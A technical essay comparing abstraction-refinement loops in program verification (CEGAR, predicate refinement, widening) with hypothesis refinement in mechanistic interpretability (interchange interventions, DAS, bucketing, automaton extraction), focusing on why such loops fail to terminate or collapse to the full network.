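# Refining interpretability abstractions: loops that never end and loops that end at the full network

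## The refinement loop in program verification and in interpretability

Abstraction refinement is a method for analysing systems too large to examine in full. An analyst writes a simpler description of the system, called an abstraction, which keeps only some of the system's distinctions. The analyst then looks for a case where the abstraction and the full system (the concrete system) disagree, restores enough detail to remove the disagreement, and tries again. Computer scientists developed the method to check hardware designs and programs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a trained neural network carries out internally, now follow much the same routine. They propose a small algorithm as an account of the network, find inputs on which the account fails, and add detail.

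The refinement loop can fail in two ways. It can go on forever because there is always another detail to restore (non-termination), or it can stop at a description as complex as the network itself or a table of the network's answers (collapse). Which failure threatens an analysis depends largely on what the analyst wanted to know and what counts as being done. Verification and interpretability differ on both points, although their loops are superficially similar.

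### The verification loop

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) described the loop that is still known by the paper's title, usually shortened to CEGAR. The loop takes a program with finitely many states and one property that every run of the program must have, such as never reaching an error state. It then repeats four steps.

1. Abstract: sort the program's states into classes and treat each class as a single state. The abstract program can step from class A to class B whenever at least one state in A can step to at least one state in B.
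2. Check: search the abstract program for a run that breaks the property. If no such run exists, the property holds and the loop stops.
3. Test the counterexample: replay the offending run on the concrete program. If the program can follow it, the run is a real bug and the loop stops.
4. Refine: if the program cannot follow it, the counterexample is spurious, a product of the grouping. Split the class responsible and go back to step 2.

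A program with twelve states, adapted from one of their examples, is small enough to work through by hand. It starts in state 1, 2 or 3, and its steps lead only from {1, 2, 3} to {4, 5, 6}, then to {7, 8, 9}, then to {10, 11, 12}. The property to prove is that it never reaches 10, 11 or 12. The first abstraction merges each group of three into one abstract state. Because state 7 has a step into the last group, the abstract program has a step from {7, 8, 9} to {10, 11, 12}, and the check finds a run through all four groups. Replayed on the concrete program, that run stops at state 9, which is the only state in its group that the program can reach and has no step into the last group. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and it arose because the abstraction grouped 9 with 7, which has a step into the last group but cannot be reached. Refinement splits the group into {9} and {7, 8}. In the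 second round no abstract run reaches the last group, so the loop stops with the property proved.

The final abstraction groups twelve states into five classes. It does not distinguish 1 from 2, or 10 from 12, and deciding this property does not require those distinctions. The loop ends once it has decided the property, when the abstraction may still be a very crude description of the program.

Even a crude abstraction can prove that a program satisfies a property, because step 1 builds the abstraction as an over-approximation. Every run of the concrete program has a counterpart in the abstract program, which usually has extra runs as well. If no abstract run breaks the property, then no concrete run can. An abstract run that does break it may be one of the extras, so it proves nothing until someone replays it on the concrete program.

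With finitely many states, the loop must reach one of its two exits, because each refinement splits a class and every class holds at least one state, so eventually there is nothing left to split. Programs with infinitely many states lack this guarantee. In the worst case, the loop ends at the full system. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that should always return to red. An abstraction that merges green and yellow into one state, "go", allows a run that stays in "go" forever, and the only possible split restores the original three colours. On larger systems the loop can stop much sooner. Clarke and colleagues also ran their tool on the design of a Fujitsu multimedia processor, with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code, on which two other model checkers had failed. The tool abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 symbolic variables, refined three times, and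 found a previously unknown bug.

They also proved that finding the coarsest refinement, the one that adds the fewest new classes, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their tool therefore makes a reasonable split instead of finding the best one. In the twelve-state program, state 8, which is neither reachable nor dangerous, stays with 7 because the rule puts leftover states on that side without checking whether doing so adds fewer classes.

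### High-level models and interchange interventions

An interpretability researcher starts with a trained network and a guess about how it works. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides the vocabulary for making that guess testable. The guess is expressed as a high-level model with a handful of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. The network is also a causal model, but it has far more variables, which are its individual activations. An alignment map assigns each high-level variable a set of activations and a translation from their values to the variable's values. It leaves the remaining activations unassigned.

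Their worked example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables to record whether the first pair matches and whether the second does, then compares them to produce the output. The authors hand-built a small network to do this. Their alignment map assigns the first variable to four neurons of the first hidden layer and the second to the next four.

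An interchange intervention tests whether the network works this way inside, which correct answers alone do not show. For example, the base input might be (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). In the base, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. In the source, the first pair does not match. The intervention runs the network on the base but replaces the activations of the four neurons aligned with the first variable with their values from the source. In the high-level model, neither pair now counts as matching, so the answer should flip to True. If the network's answer also flips, the network and the high-level model agree on this intervention.

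Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such interventions on which they agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{(b,s)}\left[\,L_{X\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\,\right]$$

The probability is over pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$ drawn from a stated distribution. $H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output on $b$ when the variable $X$ is set to the value it takes on $s$. $L_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$, translated into the high-level model's terms, after the matching activations are replaced with those from $s$. The shapes example has 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 pairs when one variable is swapped and 531,441 triples when both are swapped, each from its own source. The hand-built network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

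IIA compares only outputs. The exact notion of abstraction in Geiger and colleagues is stricter and requires the values of all high-level variables to agree after every permitted intervention. If base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, so anything it shows about internal structure comes from swaps between different inputs. Trained networks seldom reach perfect agreement, and researchers treat the score as a matter of degree. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness, meaning how closely an abstraction matches the network. Choosing a cut-off for the score is a separate problem.

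In a trained network, the activations that represent a variable rarely form a neat block of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for them by using gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activation vector. It assigns the variable to a few axes of the rotated space, makes the swap along those axes and rotates the result back before the network continues. Training changes only the rotation, not the network or the high-level model.

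### Refining a hypothesis about a known formula

From an IIA of 0.78, a researcher can infer that something is missing, but not what it is. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to use the pattern of failures to identify what is missing, which makes their method the closest in interpretability to a CEGAR loop. They demonstrate it first on a task whose answer they know.

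The input is a sequence of six tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$. Three tests apply to it: $o_1$ is true if $t_2 \neq t_4$, $o_2$ if $t_0 \neq t_5$, and $o_3$ if $t_1 = t_3$. The correct label is $o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, which is true if the first two tests are both true or the third is. After fine-tuning on inputs and labels alone, GPT-2-small, a language model with about 117 million parameters, was right 99.7% of the time. This training doesn't determine how the network computes the label. It could equally compute $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, which always gives the same label through different steps.

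Each pass of the method has four steps. The first is to keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap is evidence against the interpretation rather than a sign that the network can't do the task. The second is to find a candidate alignment. The first high-level model was deliberately poor, with a single variable, the output $o_5$. DAS found a near-perfect alignment for this variable at the final position, as expected, and a partial one earlier, at token position 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

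The observed IIA is close to what we would expect if the early site carried only $o_3$. After a swap, the network would then combine $o_1 \wedge o_2$ from the base with $o_3$ from the source, while the one-variable model predicts the source's whole answer. When $o_3$ is true in the source, which happens half the time, both answers are True. Otherwise, they agree only if $o_1 \wedge o_2$ has the same value on both inputs. If the three tests are independent fair coin flips, this has probability $(1/4)^2 + (3/4)^2 = 0.625$. The expected IIA is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625$, or about 0.81.

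Li and colleagues reach the same reading from the data, without knowing in advance what to look for. In their third step, they try the swap between every pair of sampled inputs and draw a graph whose nodes are the inputs, with an edge between two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions. The hypothesis holds exactly on any set of inputs that are all connected to each other. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard in general, so they use a greedy search. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs, repeatedly adds the input that keeps the set most densely connected, and stops when the share of connected pairs would fall below 0.98. The largest set it finds becomes a bucket. The search then removes that bucket and repeats on the remaining inputs.

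In the first pass, the main bucket contained inputs on which $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false. On those inputs the label equals $o_3$, so a site that carries only $o_3$ can be mistaken for one that carries the output. The other bucket contained inputs on which $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true. Swaps within that bucket also succeed, but this is weak evidence because the label there is True regardless of $o_3$. The informative result is that swaps between the buckets fail, which shows that the account lacks a distinction. The researcher can identify that distinction by looking at what the inputs in each bucket have in common.

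The fourth step is to check that the boundary is not an accident of the sample, by training two classifiers to predict the bucket of unseen inputs. One used the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, and the other used the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that represents a network's activations with a few features from a large dictionary. Both classifiers could predict the bucket, and their predictions largely agreed.

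The authors then made $o_4 = o_1 \wedge o_2$ a separate variable and repeated the loop. DAS located $o_4$ almost perfectly at position 81 in layer 7 and partially at position 78 in layer 5. Bucketing the partial match gave a main bucket on which $o_1$ is always false, so they split $o_4$ into $o_1$ and $o_2$. This bucket is weak evidence, since $o_4$ is false for every member and swapping it should change nothing. After two passes, they had expanded the single output variable into the whole hierarchy, with $o_1$ and $o_2$ feeding $o_4$, and $o_4$ and $o_3$ feeding the output. A separate alignment search over all the variables put $o_3$ at position 77 in layer 7, where the output variable had scored 0.78, and $o_1$ at position 78 in layer 5. The authors conclude that the network computes the formula as written and not its equivalent.

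### Entity binding and factual recall

The toy task favors the method in one respect, because there was a short formula to find and the people reading the buckets had written it. Two further experiments use language models that nobody had fine-tuned for the purpose.

In the first, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten sentences of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis is that the model works out the position of the group the question concerns, out of ten groups (one per sentence), and then fetches the name from that group. The high-level model has one variable, the position of the group. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found by hand in *Mixing Mechanisms* that this account works for groups near the beginning and end of the list but fails in the middle.

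Li and colleagues took 512 prompts that the model answers correctly and, for every pair, swapped the whole activation vector at the last token in layer 15. Only 24% of pairs were interchangeable. The search then separated questions about groups 0, 1, 2 and 9 (counting from zero) from questions about groups 3 to 8, which reproduces the earlier finding without anyone inspecting the positions one by one. A classifier that uses only the position selects new inputs on which the hypothesis has an IIA of 90%, with 81% of pairs interchangeable. The second figure is lower because a pair counts only if the swap succeeds in both directions. A classifier that uses SAE features does better, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of pairs interchangeable.

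This diagnosis is good and shows where the positional account holds, but the authors left the high-level model unchanged, with no variable to cover the other cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two more mechanisms that could cover them. The lexical mechanism outputs the sought entity from whichever group contains the entity named in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer and fails if the answer is absent from the context. A fuller high-level model would presumably include both. But researchers proposed these mechanisms by thinking about the task, and a list of the positions where the positional account fails does not by itself suggest a pointer.

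Confining an account to the inputs it fits is a legitimate kind of refinement, but the account then explains fewer inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) measure this loss in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Working with GPT-2-small on arithmetic and Boolean tasks, they let the high-level model vary with the input. They call a combined hypothesis stronger if, at a given level of faithfulness, it assigns more inputs to a model with some internal structure. The remaining inputs go to a model with no internal structure, which is trivially faithful because it has no content. By that standard, the positional account of Gemma explains only four positions out of ten, despite the impressive 98% figure.

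The second experiment studies factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B using RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an interpretability method can isolate one attribute of an entity from the others. The entities are cities, and the attribute is the language people speak there, which is entangled in the model's activations with country, continent, time zone and other attributes. The authors used a multi-task version of DAS, which trains a subspace of the activations so that swapping it changes the model's answer about language but not its answers about the other attributes. The trained subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out pairs.

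About 10% of pairs were interchangeable, and the buckets grouped cities by language. English-speaking cities formed one bucket and Spanish-speaking cities another, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remaining cities formed a residue with a very low score. When fewer buckets were allowed, English-speaking cities separated from the rest first, followed by Spanish-speaking cities. A classifier on SAE features reproduced the partition with 90% accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the training achieved partial isolation by collapsing the attribute it was supposed to isolate.

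Their negative verdict seems right, and the 98% is even weaker evidence than they take it to be. If both cities in a pair are English-speaking, swapping the language variable should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no information about language would pass that test. Refining further in this direction is also unpromising. Splitting off French next, then German, and so on would end with one bucket per language, which is close to writing out the answers.

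### What ended each run

The study has two loops, which stop for different reasons. The inner loop searches for buckets. It stops when it has found a preset number of them, $K$, or when no set of two or more remaining inputs passes the density threshold, which is 0.98 in all three experiments. Any single interchangeable pair passes, so under the second condition the search could keep removing pairs for a long time, and in practice the cap must often end it. The paper does not state $K$ for the individual runs. The threshold allows 99 failures among the 4,950 pairs in a bucket of 100 inputs, and none in a bucket of ten or fewer.

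The outer loop, which revises the high-level model, has no written stopping rule. In the toy task it stopped after two passes because the authors had arrived at $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, the units they had built the task from. A researcher who didn't know the formula might have gone on to ask how the network computes $t_2 \neq t_4$, and the method gives no reason not to. In Gemma and Llama the outer loop made a single pass and ended with a diagnosis. The authors describe the method as "structured program search" within an already specified task, and they warn that with several interacting variables the accumulated errors may leave no large buckets.

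### Where the two loops differ

Program verification and interpretability use closely related mathematics. Geiger and colleagues point out that abstract interpretation, a long-established framework in program analysis, is a special case of their theory. The two fields differ in what they require of an abstraction, and the first difference concerns the direction of error.

A verification abstraction may err only by adding runs that the program doesn't have, and these do no harm if the property still holds on them. IIA, by contrast, counts a swap against the hypothesis whether the high-level model predicts True and the network outputs False or the reverse. An interpretability hypothesis is a claim that the high-level model and the network agree, so every remaining disagreement is a reason to refine it.

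This also removes one of the ways the loop can end. In CEGAR, a counterexample can turn out to be real, in which case the analyst has found a bug in the program and the loop stops. In interpretability, the account is judged against the network. When the two disagree, the fault always lies with the high-level model or the alignment map, so there is nothing further to replay.

The remaining way for the loop to end is for the property to hold, which requires having a property to check. Clarke and colleagues start with one, and they take the first grouping of states from the comparisons in the program and the property. Interpretability has no such text to work from. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, complain that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation and that proposing candidate algorithms is largely ad hoc.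 The toy experiment comes nearest to having a fixed question, which is which of two equivalent formulas the network computes. But the one-variable hypothesis already had a near-perfect alignment at the final position. A verification tool checking whether the output variable has a faithful counterpart somewhere in the network would have confirmed this and stopped. The researchers deliberately chose the weaker site at position 77 to learn more.

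Wanting to know more is a good reason to refine, but it does not determine when to stop. If no question sets a stopping point, the obvious target is an IIA of 1, which means pursuing the exactness that CEGAR was designed to do without. That target can always be reached because, as Sun and Toneva observe, a circuit (the part of a network that carries out a given behaviour) is trivially an interpretation of itself.

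## Refinement that never ends

A refinement loop never terminates if it produces an endless series of abstractions, each finer than the last and each with a new spurious counterexample. Every step finds and repairs a fault, but the analyst never gets an answer. This can't happen on a system with finitely many states.

### The bound for finite systems

Suppose the system has $n$ states and the first abstraction sorts them into $k$ classes. Each refinement replaces at least one class with two or more smaller ones, so the number of classes rises by at least one. After $r$ refinements there are at least $k + r$ classes. The classes don't overlap and each holds at least one state, so there can never be more than $n$ of them. Therefore

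$$k + r \le n, \quad\text{or}\quad r \le n - k.$$

The program adapted from Clarke and colleagues has twelve states, initially grouped into four classes, so the loop could have made at most eight splits, and it needed one.

The bound is little help in predicting how long a loop will take. The Fujitsu design needed three refinements, though its 500 or so one-bit latches allow up to $2^{500}$ states, or about $10^{150}$. A loop that came anywhere near the bound would never finish in practice.

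### A program on which refinement diverges

Verification tools often treat a program's integers as unbounded, which gives the program infinitely many states, so there is no $n$ to put in the bound. The tools group the states using predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the variables, such as $x = 0$. Two states belong to the same class if they agree on every predicate in a finite list. A list of $m$ predicates gives at most $2^m$ classes, so each abstraction is finite. Refining it means adding predicates to the list.

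Jhala and McMillan (2006), in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*, give a three-line program on which this procedure can run forever:

```
x = i; y = j;
while (x != 0) { x--; y--; }
if (i == j) assert (y == 0);
```

The program copies $i$ and $j$ into two counters, $x$ and $y$, and subtracts one from both until $x$ reaches zero. The assertion at the end is that if $i$ and $j$ are equal, $y$ is also zero, and it always holds.

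Suppose the tool starts with no predicates. It finds new ones by working backwards from the assertion along each counterexample, computing what must be true at each earlier point for the assertion to hold. The first counterexample skips the loop, which requires $i = 0$, and reaches the assertion with $i = j$ but $y \neq 0$. The real program cannot do this, because $y = j = i = 0$. Working backwards yields five predicates: $i = j$, $x = 0$, $y = 0$, $i = 0$ and $j = 0$.

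These predicates handle the case where $i$ starts at zero, but the new abstraction records only whether each counter is zero. Subtracting one from a non-zero counter may or may not give zero, so the abstract program can make $x$ zero while $y$ stays non-zero. This produces a counterexample with one pass through the loop. It is also spurious, because if $x$ reaches zero after one pass, then $i$ and $j$ were both 1 and $y$ is also zero. The tool adds four predicates about the value 1, and the same thing happens again at 2.

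| Round | Passes through the loop in the counterexample | Predicates added | Starting values of $i$ settled so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $i=j,\ x=0,\ y=0,\ i=0,\ j=0$ | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | $x=1,\ y=1,\ i=1,\ j=1$ | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 2 | $x=2,\ y=2,\ i=2,\ j=2$ | 0, 1, 2 |

Jhala and McMillan write out the first two rounds, and the third follows the same pattern. After $r$ rounds the tool has $4r + 1$ predicates and has proved the assertion only for starting values from 0 to $r - 1$, so there are always more values left to prove.

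After the first round, the tool needed only one more predicate, $x = y$, to complete the proof. With it, the abstraction can express the statement "if $i = j$, then $x = y$". This is true when the loop begins, because $x$ is a copy of $i$ and $y$ a copy of $j$, and it stays true because each pass subtracts one from both $x$ and $y$. When the loop ends, $x$ is zero, so if $i = j$, $y$ is zero too. The predicate $x = y$ divides the states into two infinite classes, whereas $x = 1$ only separates one value of $x$ from the rest.

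Some tools instead take their predicates from a logical proof that the counterexample is impossible. This tends to produce more relevant predicates, but it can diverge in the same way. *Relaxed Stratification* (Terauchi and Unno, 2015) gives a program that shows why. One loop adds 1 to both $y$ and $z$ any number of times, and a second loop subtracts 1 from both until $z$ is back at zero. If $y$ equalled $x$ at the start, it should equal $x$ again at the end. To rule out a counterexample that passes through each loop once, the tool can use either $y = x + 1$ or $y = x + z$, and the counterexample gives it no basis for choosing between them. The predicate $y = x + z$ completes the proof, while $y = x + 1$ leads to $y = x + 2$, $y = x + 3$ and so on.

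Jhala and McMillan tested existing tools on 13 small C programs with loops, most of which fill, copy or join arrays and strings. SatAbs and Magic, which work backwards from the assertion, verified none, in most cases because the refinement step stopped producing new predicates. Blast, which takes its predicates from proofs, verified eight. On the other five, the constants in its predicates grew without limit or towards a limit too large to reach. The loops are quite ordinary, but they wrote the programs to make divergence likely, so the results don't measure how common it is.

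### Why no method terminates on every correct program

A better choice of predicates would let refinement finish on the two-counter program. *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking* (Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, 2002) points out that no method of choosing predicates works for every program, because checking even simple assertions is undecidable.

No verifier can terminate on every correct program, because we could use it to solve the halting problem. Take any program and add, after its last line, an assertion that always fails. The extended program is correct if and only if the original never halts. We could then run the verifier on the extended program while running the original alongside. Either the original would halt or the verifier would report that the extended program is correct, so we would always find out whether the original halts, which no algorithm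 can do for all programs.

Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2002) proved in *Lazy Abstraction* that no algorithm can determine, for every simple machine with two counters, whether the loop can end. It can end only if the error can really occur or some finite set of predicates rules it out. An analyst whose loop has been running for a week therefore has no general way to find out whether it is slow or endless.

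If a sufficient set of predicates exists, a tool can find it by listing all possible predicates, adding them one at a time and checking the abstraction after each. Jhala and McMillan dismiss this brute-force search as impractical because the computation needed for checking grows at least exponentially with the number of predicates. Practical methods have to narrow the search, and each way of doing so involves a tradeoff.

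### What restores termination, and at what price

Henzinger and colleagues looked for a condition on the program. Their method, lazy abstraction, is mainly a way to save work. After a counterexample, the tool finds where the real program can no longer follow it and adds new predicates only from that point on, instead of rebuilding the whole abstraction. Different parts of the program can then have different levels of detail. For one 370-line device driver, the tool needed 28 predicates in all but no more than 18 at any one point.

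They proved that the method terminates under two conditions. The program's states must fall into finitely many classes whose members can carry out the same sequences of steps, and the regions that the tool uses to describe sets of states must be unable to grow forever. Timed automata, which are finite machines with real-valued clocks, have infinitely many states but only finitely many such classes. A finite set of predicates can describe these classes, which also satisfies the condition on regions. In effect this restores the finite bound, where $n$ is now the number of classes of behaviour. Many programs don't meet these conditions. In the two-counter program, a state with $x = 5$ allows exactly five more passes and a state with $x = 6$ allows six, so there are infinitely many classes. The theorem does not cover this program, even though proving the program needs only one more predicate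 after the first round.

Jhala and McMillan restrict the predicates instead. They define a series of finite languages, $L_0 \subseteq L_1 \subseteq L_2 \subseteq \dots$, which together contain every predicate. In the simplest version, $L_k$ allows only numeric constants between $-k$ and $k$. The tool must refute each counterexample with predicates from the current language, and it moves to the next language only when that is impossible. In the two-counter program, $L_0$ excludes $x = 1$, so the tool must refute the one-pass counterexample another way. It can use $x = y$, and refinement then ends.

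The proof that this works resembles the proof of the finite bound. Each round either adds a predicate from a finite language or moves up a level. If some set of predicates is sufficient, it lies entirely in some $L_m$. Every counterexample can be refuted in $L_m$, so the tool never has to go beyond it and must eventually stop. With this change Blast verified 12 of the 13 programs, each in under 30 seconds. The remaining program needed the constant 200, which first appears in $L_{200}$, and the tool ran out of time.

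This method guarantees nothing about programs whose proofs lie outside the whole series of languages. On such programs, the tool keeps moving up levels forever. A simple example is a program that sets every entry of an array to zero and then checks them all. Its proof needs a statement about all entries at once, and these languages contain no such statements. Terauchi and Unno also object that deciding exactly whether a proof exists in a finite language takes a lot of computation for many kinds of arithmetic. They show that the tool may instead use predicates from a larger finite set, as long as it never reports failure when the smaller language contains a proof. This keeps the guarantee with less computation, but the guarantee still depends on a proof existing.

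Widening is another way to force the computation to end. The tool computes the set of reachable states step by step and, when the set keeps growing, jumps to a larger set by dropping constraints. *Counterexample Driven Refinement for Abstract Interpretation* (Gulavani and Rajamani, 2006) gives an example in which $x$ and $y$ both start between 0 and 2 and a loop adds 2 to both. After one pass, widening drops the upper limits and leaves $x \ge 0$ and $y \ge 0$. Another pass adds nothing, so the computation stops. But this set includes $x = 4, y = 0$, which the program can never reach, and the tool reports a false error.

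Gulavani and Rajamani trace such errors back to the widening step that caused them and replace that step with a more precise one. In the example, delaying the widening by one pass preserves the constraints $y \le x + 2$ and $x \le y + 2$, which exclude the false error. They prove that this refinement makes progress, meaning that any further counterexamples must eventually get longer. But longer counterexamples can keep appearing, so the refinement brings back some of the risk of running forever that widening had removed.

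Ball and his co-authors compare refinement with widening guided by an imagined oracle, which always guesses which constraints to drop and when. They prove that if a backward search from the unsafe states succeeds with the oracle's help, then a particular form of backward refinement succeeds without it. This gives an otherwise haphazard process a guarantee, but only where the oracle-guided search succeeds. On the two-counter program that search fails too, because it produces constraints about particular values, such as $x = 1$, and dropping them never produces $x = y$.

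A further remedy changes what counts as a counterexample. *Path Invariants* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2007) considers a loop that runs $n$ times. Each pass adds 1 to $a$ and 2 to $b$, or 2 to $a$ and 1 to $b$, so that $a + b = 3n$ at the end. Ordinary refinement follows one path at a time, and in round $k$ it adds the statements $i = k$, $a = k$ and $b = 2k$, where $i$ counts the passes. Beyer and his co-authors instead extract the part of the program that the path runs through, including the loop, and look for a statement that stays true however often this fragment repeats. Here the key statement is $a + b = 3i$, which helps to rule out all the longer versions of the path at once. The difficulty is now finding that statement, because their tool searches among statements of a form chosen in advance, and a program may need one of a different form.

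### Partitions of a network's activations

A network has finitely many neurons, so a loop that only splits groups of neurons must end. If an analyst sorts 1,000 neurons into 10 groups, the loop can make at most 990 splits. But an abstraction can also group the values that the neurons take. Activations are vectors of real numbers, so in principle a loop can keep dividing a region of activation space forever.

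Work on recurrent networks ran into this problem years ago. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector, its state, after each symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried to describe such networks as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. Their method maintains two automata, one that a learning algorithm proposes from the network's outputs and one derived from a partition of the network's state space into classes. When the two give different results for a sequence, the method runs the network on it. The learning algorithm then revises its automaton if that was wrong, or the method splits a class if the partition was too coarse. The partition starts as a single class, and after a more aggressive first split, each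 refinement adds exactly one class.

This works well when the network behaves like a small automaton. For networks trained on seven standard test languages, the largest of which needs five states, the method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds each. The next networks were trained to recognise balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can do this for every depth of nesting, because it would have to count without limit. Every automaton the learner proposed handled nesting up to some depth, and every counterexample raised that depth by one. The loop had reached depth 8 when it hit the 400-second time limit. The two-counter program showed the same pattern, with the value of $i$ in place of nesting depth.

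The networks had not learned the language perfectly either. Near the end of one run, the method found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although it had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training examples. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses also accepted an invalid one, "25.net", despite perfect accuracy on its training and test data. More refinement had not produced a better description of this network. After about three minutes, the learner proposed an automaton with 134 states whose agreement with the network on the training data was close to chance.

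For some networks the automata grew past 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limited time or size and returned the last automaton proposed. They also warn that finishing normally doesn't prove the automaton is right, since the two descriptions can agree and both be wrong. In one run, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

Whether such a loop can end depends on how the network uses its activation space. The extraction procedure in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, gives every input sequence its own state and merges two states only when the network's activations no longer distinguish them. Sequences can be arbitrarily long, so the automaton is finite only if the network keeps returning to activations it has already used. Henzinger and colleagues place a similar condition on programs.

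Some transformers seem to come close to meeting it on suitable tasks. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports finite automata inside GPT-2 models that track which of 60 states a series of inputs leads to. This is a favourable case because the tasks had finitely many states. But *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes attempts to extract automata from transformers as having had mixed success.

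A finite process behind the data does not guarantee a finite description of the network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states and sorted the activations into four clusters. When the visible symbols gave strong clues to the hidden state, moves between clusters matched the real process fairly well, with an error of 0.114, against 0.379 for shuffled cluster labels. When the clues were weak, the error was 0.360, against 0.367 for shuffled labels, so the clusters recovered essentially nothing. Poor prediction does not explain this failure, because all the networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. It is also hard to attribute the good match under strong clues to training, since an untrained network had an error of 0.120 in that case.

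The failure probably occurred because a good predictor can't tell which of the four hidden states the process is in. It can at best track the probability of each, and these probabilities vary with the sequence so far. X kept the number of clusters at four. Each increase in that number could match the probabilities more closely, with no obvious place to stop.

On a real computer, all of these loops would end eventually. If a network's state consists of 50 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, it has at most $2^{1600}$ possible states, or about $10^{481}$. X's transformers read sequences of 40 symbols from an alphabet of six, which allows about $10^{31}$ different sequences. Both limits are finite, but no loop could get anywhere near them.

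Even a very crude division produces too many cells to explore. Weiss and colleagues tried an older method that cuts the range of each number in half, which gives $2^{50}$ cells, or about $10^{15}$, for their smallest networks. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete automaton for any network, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states. These partial automata often agreed with the network on more than 99% of the sequences they covered. Weiss and colleagues suspect that there were so many cells that each network state the method visited got its own, which would make the automaton little more than a record of what the network had done.

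## Refinement that ends at the full network

A refinement loop collapses when it stops with an abstraction at least as complex as the network, or as a table of the network's answers. To make this exact, choose one measure of size, such as neurons, parameters or bits, and write $|A|$ for the size of the final abstraction $A$. Let $N$ be the network, $D$ the set of inputs under study, and $T_D$ the table that lists the network's answer to each input in $D$. The loop has collapsed if

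$$|A| \ge \min\left(|N|,\ |T_D|\right).$$

The size of $A$ includes whatever someone needs in order to apply it, such as an alignment map.

The table belongs in the definition because some interpretability tasks have very few inputs. The hierarchical equality task has 81, so a table of 81 True-or-False answers covers it completely. An account with 200 special cases would be far smaller than a language model with 117 million parameters, but it would be longer than the table. For most other tasks the table is impossibly long, so the network's size sets the limit on the account's length. For example, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images with 784 pixels and 256 shades per pixel.

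Collapse differs from non-termination because it needs a final abstraction to measure. On the two-counter program, the tool never produces one.

State explosion is a property of the concrete system, whose number of states grows exponentially with its number of parts. It is usually the reason for building an abstraction, and it need not lead to collapse, as the Fujitsu design showed.

An abstraction overfits when it matches the network on the inputs used to build it but fails on others. A full copy of the network can't overfit in this sense, because it agrees with the network on every input. A short rule that happens to fit ten test prompts can overfit even though it is simple. A long table compiled from a sample is complex, and it also overfits if someone applies it to new inputs.

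A collapsed loop can end at a copy of the network, at a table with one entry per input, or at a set of explicit rules that matches the network exactly but takes more space to write down. Methods that build the abstraction out of the system's own parts tend to end at a copy. *NeuroAbs* (2026), a framework for checking chip designs, is a hardware example. Its refinement step replaces a simplified statement with the original, so refining every statement would return the original design.

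### Merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) adapts CEGAR to neural networks by using smaller networks as the abstractions. The networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive and zero otherwise. The goal is to prove that the network's single output never exceeds a constant $c$ for inputs in a given range. If an abstract network's output is at least as high as the original's on every input, then proving that the abstract output never exceeds $c$ in that range proves the same for the original.

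The method shrinks the network by merging pairs of neurons in the same layer, in a way that can only raise the output. This is difficult if a neuron raises the output along one path and lowers it along another, so the method first sorts the hidden neurons by two criteria:

- A neuron is *pos* if all its outgoing weights are positive, and *neg* if they are all negative.
- A neuron is *inc* if raising its value raises the network's output, and *dec* if lowering its value raises the output.

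The method first splits each neuron that has both positive and negative outgoing weights into two copies. Both copies keep all the incoming weights, so they compute the same value as the original neuron. One copy keeps only the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps only the negative ones. The method then works backwards from the output and splits any copy that feeds both inc and dec neurons. Each hidden neuron becomes at most four neurons, and the network's output is unchanged.

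The method can merge two neurons if they are in the same layer and match on both criteria. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the two neurons' outgoing weights. Each of its incoming weights is the larger of the two neurons' corresponding weights if they are inc, and the smaller if they are dec.

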